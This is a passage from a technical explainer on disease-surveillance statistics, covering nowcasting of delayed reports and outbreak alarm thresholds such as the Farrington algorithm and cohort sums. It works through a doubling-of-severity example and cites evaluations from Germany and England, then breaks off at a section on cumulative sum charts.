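In the worked example, the cohort with doubled severity has 4 reported outcomes at the end of its first week, and 16 more are still to come. A nowcast estimates the final total from those 4 reports. The basic method comes from insurance, where companies must set aside money for claims they have not yet received. Epidemiologists have since applied it to HIV, influenza and COVID-19, as Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023) describe in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*.

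Many reports can be missing even for an ordinary infection. *Advances in Count Time Series Monitoring for Public Health Surveillance* (Salmon, 2016) gives the example of a salmonella outbreak in Germany in 2011. The final count for one of the worst weeks was 63 people who had fallen ill, but two weeks after that week the national public health institute knew of only 34.

### From delays to a final count

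The monitor first needs the delay distribution. Tallying the delays of all reports received so far would again give too much weight to short delays. In the reporting triangle of the worked example, with severity constant at 1%, 8 of the 25 reports received so far arrived in the same week as the case. This suggests a share of 32%, when the true share is 20%.

Höhle and an der Heiden, in *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, describe a correction by the statistician J. F. Lawless that works backwards from the longest delay. For each delay *d*, the monitor takes only the cohorts that are at least *d* weeks old and calculates

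*g*(*d*) = (reports with a delay of exactly *d* weeks) / (reports with a delay of *d* weeks or less).

In the example, every outcome is known within three weeks, so *F*(3) = 1. The shares for shorter delays follow from *F*(*d* − 1) = *F*(*d*) × [1 − *g*(*d*)].

| Delay | Reports so far | Share known by then, uncorrected | *g*(*d*) | Share known by then, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 8 | 32% | – | 20% |
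| 1 week | 9 | 68% | 9/15 | 50% |
| 2 weeks | 6 | 92% | 6/16 | 80% |
| 3 weeks | 2 | 100% | 2/10 | 100% |

The fraction 9/15, for example, comes from the three cohorts that are at least a week old. They have 15 reports with a delay of one week or less, of which 9 took exactly one week.

A simpler remedy is to estimate delays only from cohorts old enough for their reports to be complete, but those estimates are out of date. Johnson and colleagues tried this on the German COVID-19 admissions and found that it made the nowcasts slightly worse overall, though it seemed to help while delays were stable. With either approach, the monitor must set a maximum delay, and the nowcast will be too low if many reports take longer than that.

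The second step is to divide each cohort's reports by the share that should have arrived by its present age *a*:

nowcast = (reports so far) / *F*(*a*).

With severity at 1%, the three incomplete cohorts have 2, 5 and 8 reports. Dividing these counts by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 gives a nowcast of 10 for each cohort, whereas the uncorrected shares would give only 6.25 for the newest. For the cohort with doubled severity, the nowcast is 4/0.2 = 20, which matches the 2% severity rate estimated earlier from individual cases.

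### Uncertainty in the newest weeks

The estimate of 20 depends on four reports. A Poisson count with a mean of 4 has a standard deviation of 2, the square root of its mean. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies both the count and its standard deviation by five, so the standard deviation of the estimate is 10. The nowcast therefore removes the bias from right truncation without adding any information. An exact 95% interval for the mean, given four reports, runs from 1.1 to 10.2. After the division, the interval is about 5 to 51, which includes the normal number of outcomes, 10.

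The standard deviation of 10 measures the nowcast's error as an estimate of the underlying severity. The nowcast comes a little closer to the final count, since that count includes the reports already received. If the expected total is *m* and the delays are known exactly, the gap between the nowcast and the final count has a standard deviation of √[*m*(1 − *F*)/*F*]. The table shows both figures for the cohort with 20 expected outcomes.

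| End of week | Share expected so far | Expected reports | Standard deviation of the nowcast | Standard deviation of the gap from the final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 80% | 16 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 100% | 20 | 4.5 | 0 |

Simple division fails when no reports have arrived. Zero divided by 0.2 gives an estimate of zero with no apparent uncertainty, but a week without early reports is compatible, at the 95% level, with up to 15 expected outcomes.

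These calculations assume that the monitor knows the delays and that reports arrive independently. Johnson and colleagues drop both assumptions and estimate uncertainty from past errors. They repeat the nowcast for many earlier dates, each time using only the reports available on that date, and compare the results with what arrived later. For each age of the data, they then fit a negative binomial distribution to the missing reports, which allows for more variation than the Poisson model does (*overdispersion*). By default the method uses a history three times as long as the longest delay, half to estimate delays and half to measure errors. The intervals reflect the usual fluctuations in reporting speed, but they can be far too narrow if reporting changes in a new way.

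Salmon adjusts the alarm threshold to match the incomplete count, so the monitor can raise an alarm without correcting the count.

### The German E. coli outbreak of 2011

Between May and July 2011, contaminated sprouts caused one of the largest recorded outbreaks of Shiga toxin-producing *E. coli*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. It led to haemolytic-uraemic syndrome (HUS), a dangerous complication that damages the kidneys, in 855 people. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute, needed to know how many HUS patients hospitals were admitting each day. Reports went from hospitals to local health departments, then to the state, then to the institute, and arrived a median of five to six days after the patient's admission.

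The institute circulated daily nowcasts from June 2. After the outbreak, Höhle and an der Heiden compared several methods on the 658 HUS patients with a known date of admission. For each day from June 2 to July 4, they used only the reports available by then to estimate admissions on each day from 3 to 12 days earlier, which made 330 nowcasts per method. They left out the three newest days because those estimates were too affected by chance to be worth communicating.

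Their basic Bayesian model describes each day's count in three steps. The expected number of admissions, *λ*, has a gamma distribution. The final count *N* has a Poisson distribution with mean *λ*. Each of the *N* admissions has been reported to the institute by now with probability *q*, which is *F*(*a*) in the earlier notation, so the number of reports so far has a binomial distribution given *N*.

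The delay shares are also uncertain, so the model gives them a generalized Dirichlet distribution, a flexible distribution for shares that add up to 1. New reports can update this distribution by simple arithmetic, even though the recent data are truncated. The computer then draws hundreds of plausible sets of delay shares, calculates the probability of every possible final count under each set, and averages those probabilities. No possible final count is lower than the number already reported.

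How much the starting assumptions matter is easiest to see when *q* is known. If the gamma distribution has shape *α* and rate *β*, and *n* reports have arrived, the expected final count is

*n* + (1 − *q*)(*α* + *n*)/(*β* + *q*).

Suppose the monitor in the worked example expects about 10 outcomes a week, with a standard deviation of 3.2 (*α* = 10, *β* = 1). Four reports in the first week then give an estimate of 13.3 instead of 20. If no reports have arrived, the estimate is 6.7 instead of zero. A vaguer assumption, with the same mean but a standard deviation of 10, gives 17.3 for four reports. Strong assumptions make the nowcast less erratic, but they pull the estimate towards the normal level even when outcomes have really doubled.

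Höhle and an der Heiden also built a larger model, which assumes that admissions follow a smooth curve and that reporting delays changed on May 23. On that day, officials asked health authorities to pass on suspected HUS cases directly, without the usual quality checks, and reporting became noticeably faster. The table compares each method's estimates with the final counts.

| Method | Typical error (admissions) | Final counts outside the 95% interval |
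|---|---|---|
| Division by the expected share, with a normal approximation | 2.50 | 16% |
| Bayesian, ignoring truncation | 2.37 | 7% |
| Bayesian, correcting for truncation | 2.51 | 5% |
| Bayesian, with a smooth curve and a change on May 23 | 1.87 | 9% |

Simple division had about the same typical error as the basic Bayesian models, but its intervals missed the final count three times as often as they should have. One reason was that it predicted zero with certainty whenever no reports had arrived. The model with changing delays was the most accurate, although its intervals were somewhat too narrow.

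Correcting for truncation seems to have barely improved the predictions, and for the most recent days the uncorrected version did better. This was luck, because ignoring truncation gives too much weight to short delays, and the real delays had become shorter after May 23. When Höhle and an der Heiden simulated reports with constant delays, the corrected version did better however old the data were.

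The larger model also had an advantage because its designers knew when and why reporting had changed. It was still no better than the others early in the outbreak, when the counts were highest, because its flexible curve extrapolated too far from a few observations. Estimating delays from only the last 25 days improved the basic Bayesian nowcasts a little, and it did not require knowing when or why reporting had changed.

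### When reporting speeds up or slows down

Even when the monitor sorts reports by cohort, an unannounced change in reporting speed can look exactly like a change in harm. The next table shows four hypothetical cohorts of 1,000 cases. The last column gives the nowcast at the end of the first week if the monitor still expects 20% of reports to have arrived by then.

| Cohort | Same week | After 1 week | After 2 weeks | After 3 weeks | Later | First nowcast |
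|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 1%, usual delays | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Severity 2%, usual delays | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Severity 1%, faster reporting | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Severity 2%, slower reporting | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

For two weeks, faster reporting produces the same reports as doubled severity. The nowcast falls from 20 to 12.5 only in the following week, when no more reports come in. Slower reporting makes a cohort with doubled severity look normal for four weeks, until the late reports start to arrive.

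The expected number of first-week reports is *N* × *s* × *f*(0), where *N* is the number of cases, *s* is severity and *f*(0) is the share of reports that arrive in the first week. *N* is known, but doubling *s* has the same effect as doubling *f*(0), so the first-week count cannot separate them. Later reports give the ratios between *f*(0), *f*(1) and so on, but not what share of the total those weeks account for. The correction for truncation does not help, because it uses only these ratios, and a cohort in its first week has none.

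In practice, faster reporting often changes the ratios as well. If the shares became 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a cohort with unchanged severity would produce 4 reports in its first week and 3 in its second. The second week would account for 43% of the reports so far, instead of the usual 60%. But with only seven reports, the standard error of that percentage is about 19 points, so the monitor would probably not detect the change.

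More elaborate models have the same problem. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* (Günther, Bender and colleagues, 2020) allows the delay distribution to change over time, which helps once enough reports have arrived to show the change. Before that, a model can separate more harm from faster reporting in a surge of early reports only by relying on its assumptions about how quickly each can change.

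Reporting delays do change. Salmon treats the delays for one type of salmonella in Germany as stable only until March 2013, when a new law required daily notification to the national institute. Wolffram and colleagues note that delays tend to be longer when case numbers are high and the health system is under strain. This is a particular problem for an alarm, because a surge in harm may delay the reports needed to detect it.

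Other data, such as timestamps for the case, the outcome, and the submission and arrival of the report, can help to separate the two explanations. The monitor can use timestamps to check whether the delays after the outcome have become shorter, and whether a change began with a certain date of report or a certain date of case. The German instruction of May 23 affected every report from that day on, including those about patients admitted earlier, whereas higher severity in new cases would not change how quickly reports about older cohorts arrive.

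If all delay in the worked example were administrative and the office cleared its backlog in week 0, the older cohorts would produce 15 reports that week instead of the usual 8. If only the new cohort had more reports than usual, higher severity would be the more likely explanation, unless something had sped up reporting for new cases alone.

An audit measures reporting speed directly. Staff search hospital records or contact a sample of recent cases, and check how many of the outcomes they find had already reached the monitor. This is slow for rare harms, because distinguishing a reported share of 40% from one of 20% with confidence takes roughly 50 outcomes, as many as the example normally produces in five weeks. An audit also cannot find harm that has not happened yet, so it measures delays in reporting but not changes in how quickly harm develops.

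A third option is to compare the serious outcome with another one that passes through the same reporting system but should not be affected by the new danger. If the comparison outcome occurs at a constant rate *r* per case and has the same delays, the ratio of first-week reports is

[*s* × *f*(0)] / [*r* × *f*(0)] = *s*/*r*.

Comparing the two outcomes cancels out the delay. This adds little noise if the comparison outcome normally produces 50 first-week reports, since the relative standard deviation for four serious reports rises only from 50% to 52%. The method fails if reporting speeds up for only one outcome. Höhle and an der Heiden list media attention and doctors' awareness of HUS among the influences on reporting in 2011, and neither would necessarily have sped up reports of other illnesses.

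### Accuracy in recent evaluations

Wolffram and colleagues tested eight nowcasting models in real time between November 2021 and April 2022. They used German data on COVID-19 hospital admissions, of which about 50–60% were known on the day of the positive test and around 85% after two weeks. After 70 days, the count would still rise by more than 3%. The models removed much of the bias from late reporting, but most teams underestimated the longest delays, so their nowcasts were slightly too low. Almost all prediction intervals were too narrow. For the most recent days, the average of all the models performed best.

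With counts this large, uncertainty about the delays is a bigger problem than random variation. If a date will eventually have 1,000 admissions and 55% have been reported, Poisson variation alone gives an error of about 3%. But if the true share is 50% or 60% and the nowcast is based on 55%, it is wrong by about 9%. For rare outcomes, such as those in the worked example, random variation is the bigger problem in the newest weeks.

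Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*, tried to correct the narrow intervals. They multiplied each model's prediction of the missing reports by a factor learned from its past errors. The most flexible version used a separate factor for each age of the data. Nearly all the models improved, and their intervals contained the final count more often, but no single model was more accurate overall than a simple average of the uncorrected models.

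Johnson and colleagues (2026) got better intervals on the German data from their simple method based on past errors. Its 50% intervals contained 55% of the final counts, and its 95% intervals contained 96%. These figures pool data from 0 to 28 days old, so they are weak evidence about the newest day. With half as much history, the 95% intervals contained only 90% of the final counts.

The method's error score more than doubled when Johnson and colleagues applied national reporting delays to children under five, whose average delay was the shortest of any age group. The increase came mainly from nowcasts that were too high. Nowcasts will also be too high if reporting speeds up unnoticed.

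*An application of nowcasting methods* (Mellor, Tang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the past week's laboratory-confirmed norovirus cases in England every Sunday during the winter of 2023/24. About 20% of each week's cases entered the database only after the week had ended. Two models corrected the past week's partial counts for delay: a generalized additive model, which fits smooth curves to the case dates and delays, and a Bayesian model called epinowcast. Two others ignored the partial counts and forecast from earlier weeks, and one of these also used symptoms that people had entered into the NHS 111 online health service.

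| Method | Average daily error (cases) | Coverage of daily 50% intervals | Coverage of daily 90% intervals | Average weekly error (cases) | Coverage of weekly 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's count | 7.7 | – | – | 29.7 | – |
| Forecast from earlier weeks | 7.2 | 53% | 90% | 34.0 | 83% |
| Forecast with NHS 111 data | 15.4 | 35% | 72% | 100.4 | 65% |
| epinowcast | 4.1 | 64% | 88% | 22.4 | 96% |
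| Generalized additive model | 3.4 | 57% | 89% | 16.0 | 78% |

Using the partial counts roughly halved the daily error. The benefit came mainly from the start of the week, for which the data were nearly complete, and shrank towards Sunday, the newest day. Johnson and colleagues later ran their simple method on the same data and also found Sunday the hardest day for all the methods. For days at least four days old, their method did about as well as the more complex generalized additive model. The generalized additive model was most useful for Sunday, where it gave narrower intervals.

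In the week ending January 14, 2024, unusually few cases reached the database promptly, so both models that relied on partial counts predicted too few cases. The forecast from earlier weeks was unaffected. Such a forecast is a useful check on a sudden slowdown in reporting, but it would miss a sudden rise in illness because it uses no data from the current week. The NHS 111 data were available immediately and could have filled this gap, but adding them doubled the daily error. Mellor and colleagues suggest that the symptoms may have been too general, or may not have appeared earlier than the laboratory cases.

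## Alarm thresholds for a single period

The simplest alarm predicts how many reports the current period would bring if nothing had changed, and goes off if the actual number exceeds a high quantile of that prediction, such as the 99% quantile. This is the smallest number that the count has at least a 99% chance of being at or below. In *Statistical methods for the prospective detection of infectious disease outbreaks*, Unkel, Farrington and colleagues (2011) relate this approach to the Shewhart chart of 1931, an industrial control chart that signals when a measurement lies too many standard deviations from its mean.

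In the worked example, the weekly number of reports has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10. Its 99% quantile is 18, so the monitor raises an alarm at 19 or more reports. If severity is unchanged, the probability of a false alarm in a given week is 0.72%, or about one every 139 weeks. The table shows what happens after severity doubles.

| | Week 0 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
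| Expected reports | 12 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Chance of an alarm in that week | 4% | 18% | 44% | 62% |
| Chance of at least one alarm so far | 4% | 21% | 56% | 83% |

The average detection time is about 2.5 weeks, counting an alarm in week 0 as zero. If every report arrived in the week of the case, the weekly chance of an alarm would be 62% from the start and the average would be 0.6 weeks. The reporting delay therefore adds almost two weeks to the average.

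Unkel and colleagues expect single-period thresholds to detect a large outbreak well if it starts in the current period, but to detect gradual rises less well. Late reporting makes these thresholds less suited to detecting a sudden doubling of severity, because the reports rise gradually. Cumulative charts are one way to detect such a rise, because they add up evidence over several weeks.

### The Farrington algorithm

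The example assumes that the monitor knows the baseline. In practice the monitor has to estimate it from past counts, which vary with the season, drift over the years and include earlier outbreaks.

A quick solution is to use only the recent past. The CDC's C1 method calculates its threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven periods. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2016) applied C1 to German reports from 2011 of *Salmonella* Newport, a rare type of salmonella. C1 raised alarms during a known outbreak, but the outbreak then became part of the baseline and raised the threshold so much that C1 would have missed a smaller outbreak soon afterwards. A lasting rise in severity would cause the same problem, because after seven weeks the baseline would contain only data from the higher level.

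The Farrington algorithm, published in 1996, looks back several years. Salmon and colleagues describe it as the current method of choice at European public health institutes, mainly because it works on many diseases without separate tuning for each. It begins by fitting a regression to past counts, in which the expected count *μ*(*t*) and the variance are

log *μ*(*t*) = *α* + *βt*, variance = *φμ*(*t*).

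The coefficient *β* captures a long-term trend, and *φ* measures overdispersion, with *φ* = 1 for a Poisson distribution. The original version accounts for seasonal variation by using only weeks from the same time of year. It takes the matching week and the three weeks on either side of it from each of four past years, which gives 28 values.

Past outbreaks would raise the baseline and make the alarm less sensitive. The algorithm therefore calculates how far each past count lies from its expected value, in units close to standard deviations. It weights unusually high counts by one divided by the square of this distance, then fits the regression again. A week four units above expectation gets one-sixteenth the weight of an ordinary week. Unkel and colleagues note that this reduces the bias from past outbreaks but does not remove it.

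The last step is the threshold. Adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected count works badly for small counts, whose distribution has a longer tail on the high side. The original algorithm therefore raises counts to the power 2/3, which makes a Poisson distribution roughly symmetrical, sets the threshold on that scale and converts it back:

threshold = *μ* × [1 + (2/3) × *z* × √(*φμ* + *v*) / *μ*]^(3/2).

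Here *v* is the variance of the estimated baseline, and *z* is 2.58 for an intended false-alarm chance of 0.5%. Suppose a monitor expects one report a week, knows this baseline exactly, and the counts are not overdispersed. The ordinary normal threshold is 3.6, so four reports set off an alarm, which happens by chance in 1.9% of weeks. The formula above gives a threshold of 4.5, so an alarm takes five reports, and false alarms occur in 0.4% of weeks.

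An improved version, often called the flexible Farrington algorithm, changes most of these steps. The table follows the settings that Salmon and colleagues list.

| | Original | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| Past weeks in the regression | Only those near the same date in earlier years | All weeks of several earlier years |
| Season | Through the choice of weeks | A separate level for each of 10 parts of the year |
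| Trend | Only if statistically significant | Whether or not it is significant |
| Most recent weeks left out of the baseline | 3 | 26 |
| Distance above which a past count loses weight | 1 | 2.58 |
| Threshold | Normal quantile, with or without the 2/3 power | Quantile of the negative binomial distribution |

The longer gap of 26 weeks keeps the early weeks of an outbreak out of the baseline used to detect it. The higher cut-off for down-weighting keeps the threshold from being set too low. About one ordinary week in six has a count more than one standard deviation above expectation, so the original rule reduced the weight of many counts that were only a little high, which made the data look less variable than they were. On the *Salmonella* Newport reports, the improved version raised fewer alarms than the original and still detected the 2011 outbreak.

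The UK Health Security Agency runs the improved version every week with a false-alarm chance of 0.5% per disease, as Simms, Charlett and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*. Staff receive a score for each disease, calculated as the observed count minus the expected count, divided by the threshold minus the expected count. With 10 reports expected and a threshold of 18, a count of 22 scores 12/8 = 1.5. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* explains that the system ranks diseases by this score so that investigators can start with the highest.

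The regression can correct only for the variables it includes. During the German *E. coli* outbreak of 2011, reports of campylobacter, another cause of diarrhoea, also rose. Salmon and colleagues attribute this to greater awareness and more testing for gut infections, not to more illness. Their more elaborate Bayesian model includes an indicator for those weeks, along with humidity and the Christmas and New Year holidays. This works when the monitor knows of the disturbance, but an unrecorded burst of publicity will still set off the alarm.

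### Overdispersion and an uncertain baseline

Serious outcomes can occur in clusters, reports arrive in batches, and severity varies a little from week to week, so real counts are usually overdispersed. The improved Farrington algorithm allows for this by using a negative binomial distribution with variance *φμ*.

Suppose the weekly count of reports in the worked example still averages 10 but has a variance of 20, so *φ* = 2. The chance of 19 or more reports in a week rises from 0.72% to 4.4%. False alarms then occur every 23 weeks on average rather than the expected 139, six times as often.

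The threshold has to rise from 19 to 24 to bring the false-alarm chance back to 0.7%. If the higher counts are overdispersed to the same degree, this lowers the chance of an alarm in week 3, when severity has doubled and the expected count is 20, from 62% to 27%. Better modelling can recover this loss only if it explains some of the extra variation, for example by adjusting for a day of the week when few reports arrive.

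The baseline is also uncertain, especially for a new system with a short history. If the baseline in the example came from only ten weeks with 100 reports in total, allowing for this uncertainty would raise the chance of a false alarm at 19 reports from 0.7% to about 1.0%. Salmon and colleagues note that the negative binomial quantile in the improved algorithm is calculated as if the estimated mean and overdispersion were exact. They still find it easier for epidemiologists to interpret than an alternative that includes the uncertainty in the mean, because the alternative can produce very high thresholds.

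### Thresholds for a proportion

A severity rate is a proportion, so its threshold has to change with the number of cases. In the example, doubling the cases raises the expected number of reports as much as doubling the severity rate does. If the cases doubled and the threshold stayed at 19, the monitor would have a 62% chance of a false alarm in week 3.

If severity is unchanged, the expected number of reports is the normal severity rate *s*₀ multiplied by the denominator of the convolutional ratio. Setting the threshold at the 99% quantile of a Poisson distribution with this mean raises it to 22 reports in week 0 and 32 in week 3. The monitor can divide both the count and the threshold by the denominator to plot a severity rate, but the alarms will be the same.

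Many monitoring systems instead treat the proportion as normally distributed. For rare outcomes this sets the threshold too low, for the same reason as with small counts. Suppose a hospital performs 100 operations a month, 1% of operations normally lead to a serious outcome, and all outcomes are known. The standard deviation of the monthly rate is then about one percentage point. For a false-alarm chance of 0.5%, the normal approximation gives a threshold of 3.6%, so four serious outcomes raise an alarm. But the binomial distribution gives a 1.8% chance of four or more, nearly four times the intended chance. The correct threshold is five, because the chance of five or more is 0.3%. With 1,000 operations the error is much smaller, and the normal threshold gives a false-alarm chance of about 0.7%.

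*Is the answer to everything Gaussian?*, a blog post by an applied statistician, examines a published system that tracked the share of daily reports in each of 14 symptom groups. For most groups, the system raised an alarm when the share was more than two standard deviations above its recent mean. In one published chart, the threshold was above 100%, which no share can exceed.

The post tests this rule on simulated days with 25 reports each, using 21 past days as the baseline. The chance of a false alarm was meant to be about 2.5%, but it varied with the true share and reached 7% when the share was low. At that rate, 145 days would produce about ten false alarms. A beta-binomial threshold, which accounts for both the binomial variation and the uncertainty in the estimated share, stayed slightly below 2.5%. A rule that assumes no particular distribution did too. It raises an alarm when today's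 share is higher than each of the last 39. If all 40 values are independent and come from the same distribution, the newest is the highest with probability 1/40, or 2.5%. After one extreme day, however, this rule misses almost any rise for the next 39 days.

All these thresholds gave more false alarms when the simulated days were correlated, although the increase was slightly smaller for the rule based on the last 39 values. Surveillance data are usually correlated, so false alarms are often more likely than stated, even when the threshold is based on the right distribution.

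The denominator can cause false alarms too. In 2020, Simms and colleagues adapted the Farrington algorithm to daily COVID-19 cases in 316 English local authorities and adjusted for the number of tests. From March 8, 2021, secondary school pupils began taking regular rapid tests. The surge in testing first lowered the share of positive tests. When testing fell about a week later, the share rose and more local authorities received a red rating. The team decided this was an artefact and removed the number of tests from the model. That was reasonable for a system mainly concerned with case numbers, but a severity alarm must keep its denominator because growth in cases would otherwise set it off.

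### Counting by date of report or waiting for complete data

None of these thresholds accounts for right truncation. If the monitor compares an incomplete cohort with a threshold set for complete cohorts, the alarm will almost never go off for the most recent weeks. Surveillance agencies have usually avoided the problem in one of two ways.

The English system counted infections by the date of the report, so each count was complete at once. Noufaily, Farrington and colleagues warn in *Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks From Laboratory Data With Reporting Delays* that this method distorts the pattern of infections over time. A laboratory that sends several weeks of results in one batch creates a spike even when nothing unusual has happened among patients.

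The other solution is to wait. Simms and colleagues left the two most recent days off their COVID-19 charts and marked the last four as uncertain. They could keep the wait short because laboratories reported about 90% of results by the fourth day. The wait would have been much longer for the infections that Noufaily and colleagues studied, where the median delay was typically two to three weeks. Salmon describes a compromise at the Robert Koch Institute, whose system rechecked each of the last six weeks every day, so a week could still set off an alarm once enough of its reports had arrived.

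### Adding up the newest cohorts

Noufaily and colleagues count by the date of the patient's sample but do not wait. Each week, they add up all reports so far from the current cohort and the *m* cohorts before it. They compare this sum with the number that should have arrived by now:

*E*(*t*) = *μ*(*t*)*F*(0) + *μ*(*t*−1)*F*(1) + … + *μ*(*t*−*m*)*F*(*m*).

The expected final counts *μ* come from the improved Farrington regression, and the shares *F* come from recent cohorts that are complete. In the worked example with *m* = 2, the expected number of reports is 2 + 5 + 8 = 15.

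A larger *m* gives a larger and more stable count but dilutes a new rise with reports from older, unaffected cohorts. Noufaily and colleagues calculated this trade-off for a doubling from 10 infections a week, with a mean reporting delay of 1.4 weeks. An outbreak counts as detected only if an alarm occurs by the time every cohort in the sum belongs to the outbreak. The average detection delay includes only detected outbreaks.

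| Earlier cohorts included (*m*) | Outbreaks detected | Average delay of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 0 weeks |
| 1 | 71% | 0.9 weeks |
| 2 | 96% | 1.4 weeks |
| 3 | 99.8% | 1.7 weeks |
| 4 | 100% | 1.9 weeks |

These results look better than those of the worked example partly because the threshold was lower, with a false-alarm chance of about 2.5% a week. The calculation also treats the baseline and the delays as known. For real data, Noufaily and colleagues chose the smallest *m* for which each longer delay accounted for less than 10% of reports, which gave values from 2 to 4.

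The threshold also allows for unstable reporting. If the final counts have overdispersion *φ* and the delays have overdispersion *ψ*, the variance of the sum is

*ψE*(*t*) + (*φ* − *ψ*) × [*μ*(*t*)*F*(0)² + … + *μ*(*t*−*m*)*F*(*m*)²].

The method estimates *ψ* from how closely the delays in the newest cohorts match the usual pattern, and never sets it below *φ*. In the example, the variance is 15 when *φ* = *ψ* = 1 and about 26 when *ψ* = 3. A change in reporting speed therefore raises the threshold once it has altered the pattern of delays within the recent cohorts.

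Noufaily and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of 96 combinations of infection frequency, delay, outbreak size and *m*. Setting *m* = 2 worked well when delays were short but missed too many outbreaks when delays were long, and *m* = 4 was better in those cases. Within 12 weeks, the method typically detected more than 99% of outbreaks that raised the weekly count by at least two standard deviations, and detection usually took less than four weeks on average.

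The simulations also included delays that changed gradually. When delays shortened by about 7% a year, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.5% to 1.8% for an infection with 100 cases a week. It rose little or not at all for infections with ten or fewer cases a week, because their counts are too noisy for such a small shift to matter. The simulations did not include an abrupt change such as the German instruction of May 23, 2011.

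The final test applied the method to 12 real infections over 52 weeks, using only the reports available at the time, and compared it with the improved Farrington algorithm applied afterwards to complete data. Each flagged 27 weeks in total, but not the same ones. For one campylobacter species, the Farrington algorithm flagged 14 weeks and the new method 6, while for one rare salmonella the Farrington algorithm flagged 6 and the new method 10. The new method tended to miss single-week spikes and to detect longer runs of moderately high counts. These results suggest that incomplete data weakened detection only slightly, but nobody knows which flagged weeks were true outbreaks. The test also left out the most relevant competitor, the existing system, which uses counts by date of report.

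### A separate threshold for each cohort

Salmon and her co-authors set a separate threshold for each cohort. Their method models every cell of the reporting triangle, treating the empty cells as missing data. The number of reports from cohort *t* with a delay of *d* weeks has a negative binomial distribution with mean *μ*(*t*)*f*(*d*), and a single regression estimates trend, season and delays. The method then uses the fitted regression to simulate how many reports a cohort of a given age should have by now, and takes a high quantile of these simulated counts as the threshold. The simulations include the uncertainty in the estimated baseline and delays.

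The threshold for a cohort then rises as its reports come in. For *Salmonella* Newport patients who fell ill in week 42 of 2011, it was 1 report at the end of week 43 and 2 or 3 a week later, depending on how it was calculated. Salmon prefers to adjust the threshold rather than use a nowcast to adjust the count, because epidemiologists can then investigate actual patients instead of "imaginary cases".

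Salmon tested the method on 420 simulated series with outbreaks, using the delays of German salmonella reports. The median time to an alarm was one week, compared with two weeks for both the same method without delay correction and the improved Farrington algorithm. The false-alarm rate for each cohort at each age stayed below the intended 5%. The advantage over the Farrington algorithm disappeared after three weeks, by which time 76% of reports had arrived.

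In the real outbreak of *Salmonella* Newport, the correction did not make the first alarm any earlier, because the count rose so steeply that all the methods raised it in week 44. The National Reference Centre for Salmonella had noticed the outbreak without any algorithm, from a cluster of samples from one clinic. The evidence for earlier detection therefore comes from simulations, which used the same constant delays throughout.

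Noufaily and colleagues include the uncertainty of both the baseline and the delays in the variance, and their paper reports a test with gradually changing delays. Salmon incorrectly criticises their method for ignoring estimation uncertainty and says that nobody had tested it with changing delays. Salmon could not compare the two methods directly because no software for theirs was available.

### The methods compared on the worked example

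Both research groups aimed to detect rises in the number of infections, not in their severity. To monitor severity, one can set the expected final count *μ*(*t*) to the normal severity rate multiplied by the known number of cases, *s*₀*N*(*t*), though neither group tested this use.

The next table applies each approach to the doubling of severity in the worked example, with Poisson counts and known delays. The thresholds keep the chance of a false alarm below 0.75% a week. The last four columns give the chance of an alarm in each week, regardless of any earlier alarms.

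| Reports that the monitor counts | Alarm at | Week 0 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that arrive this week | 19 | 4% | 18% | 44% | 62% |
| Newest cohort only | 7 | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Three newest cohorts added up (*m* = 2) | 26 | 3% | 22% | 79% | 79% |
| Four newest cohorts added up (*m* = 3) | 39 | 2% | 13% | 58% | 95% |
| Four newest cohorts, each with its own threshold | 8, 13, 18 and 21 | 6% | 25% | 51% | 72% |
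| Complete cohorts only | 19 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 62% |

Waiting for complete cohorts gives the worst early warning, because even in week 3 it does no better than counting by date of report. Adding up three cohorts nearly doubles the chance of an alarm in week 2 compared with counting by date of report, because by then all the reports in the sum come from the more dangerous cases. Separate thresholds do slightly better in the first two weeks and worse later.

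Separate thresholds also require four tests a week. If each test used the 99% quantile, about 2.5% of weeks without a change would have at least one false alarm, so the example uses stricter thresholds. Salmon warns that the same cohort can set off an alarm several weeks in a row and tire the people who have to respond. Sums of several cohorts also produce false alarms in consecutive weeks, because successive sums share most of their reports.

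No method has much chance of detecting a rise in week 0. Looking only at the newest cohort works best that week, with an 11% chance, but it never improves because it discards each cohort's later reports.

Counting by date of report has one advantage, which is that the count soon returns to normal when reporting becomes faster and harm does not change. Suppose that 40% of reports now arrive in the first week and the other 60% in the second. The weekly count by date of report rises to 15 in week 1 and is back at 10 by week 3. The sum of the three newest cohorts settles at 24 instead of the expected 15, so it has a 37% chance of a false alarm every week until the monitor updates the delay distribution. The adjustment for unstable delays would raise *ψ* to about 3 and the threshold from 26 to about 30. That would reduce the weekly chance of a false alarm to roughly 13%, still about 20 times the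 intended rate.

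## Cumulative sum charts

A single-week threshold uses only the current week's count. In the worked example, two successive weeks with 18 reports each would not set off an alarm at 19, although they are much less likely to occur by chance than one week with 19. The CUSUM chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, carries evidence over from week to week, so two moderately high counts can together raise an alarm.

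The standard theory assumes that each observation is complete when it arrives. In the worked example, this means every serious outcome becomes known in the week of the case. The weekly count then has a Poisson distribution whose mean jumps from 10 to 20 in week 0.

### From weekly counts to a running sum

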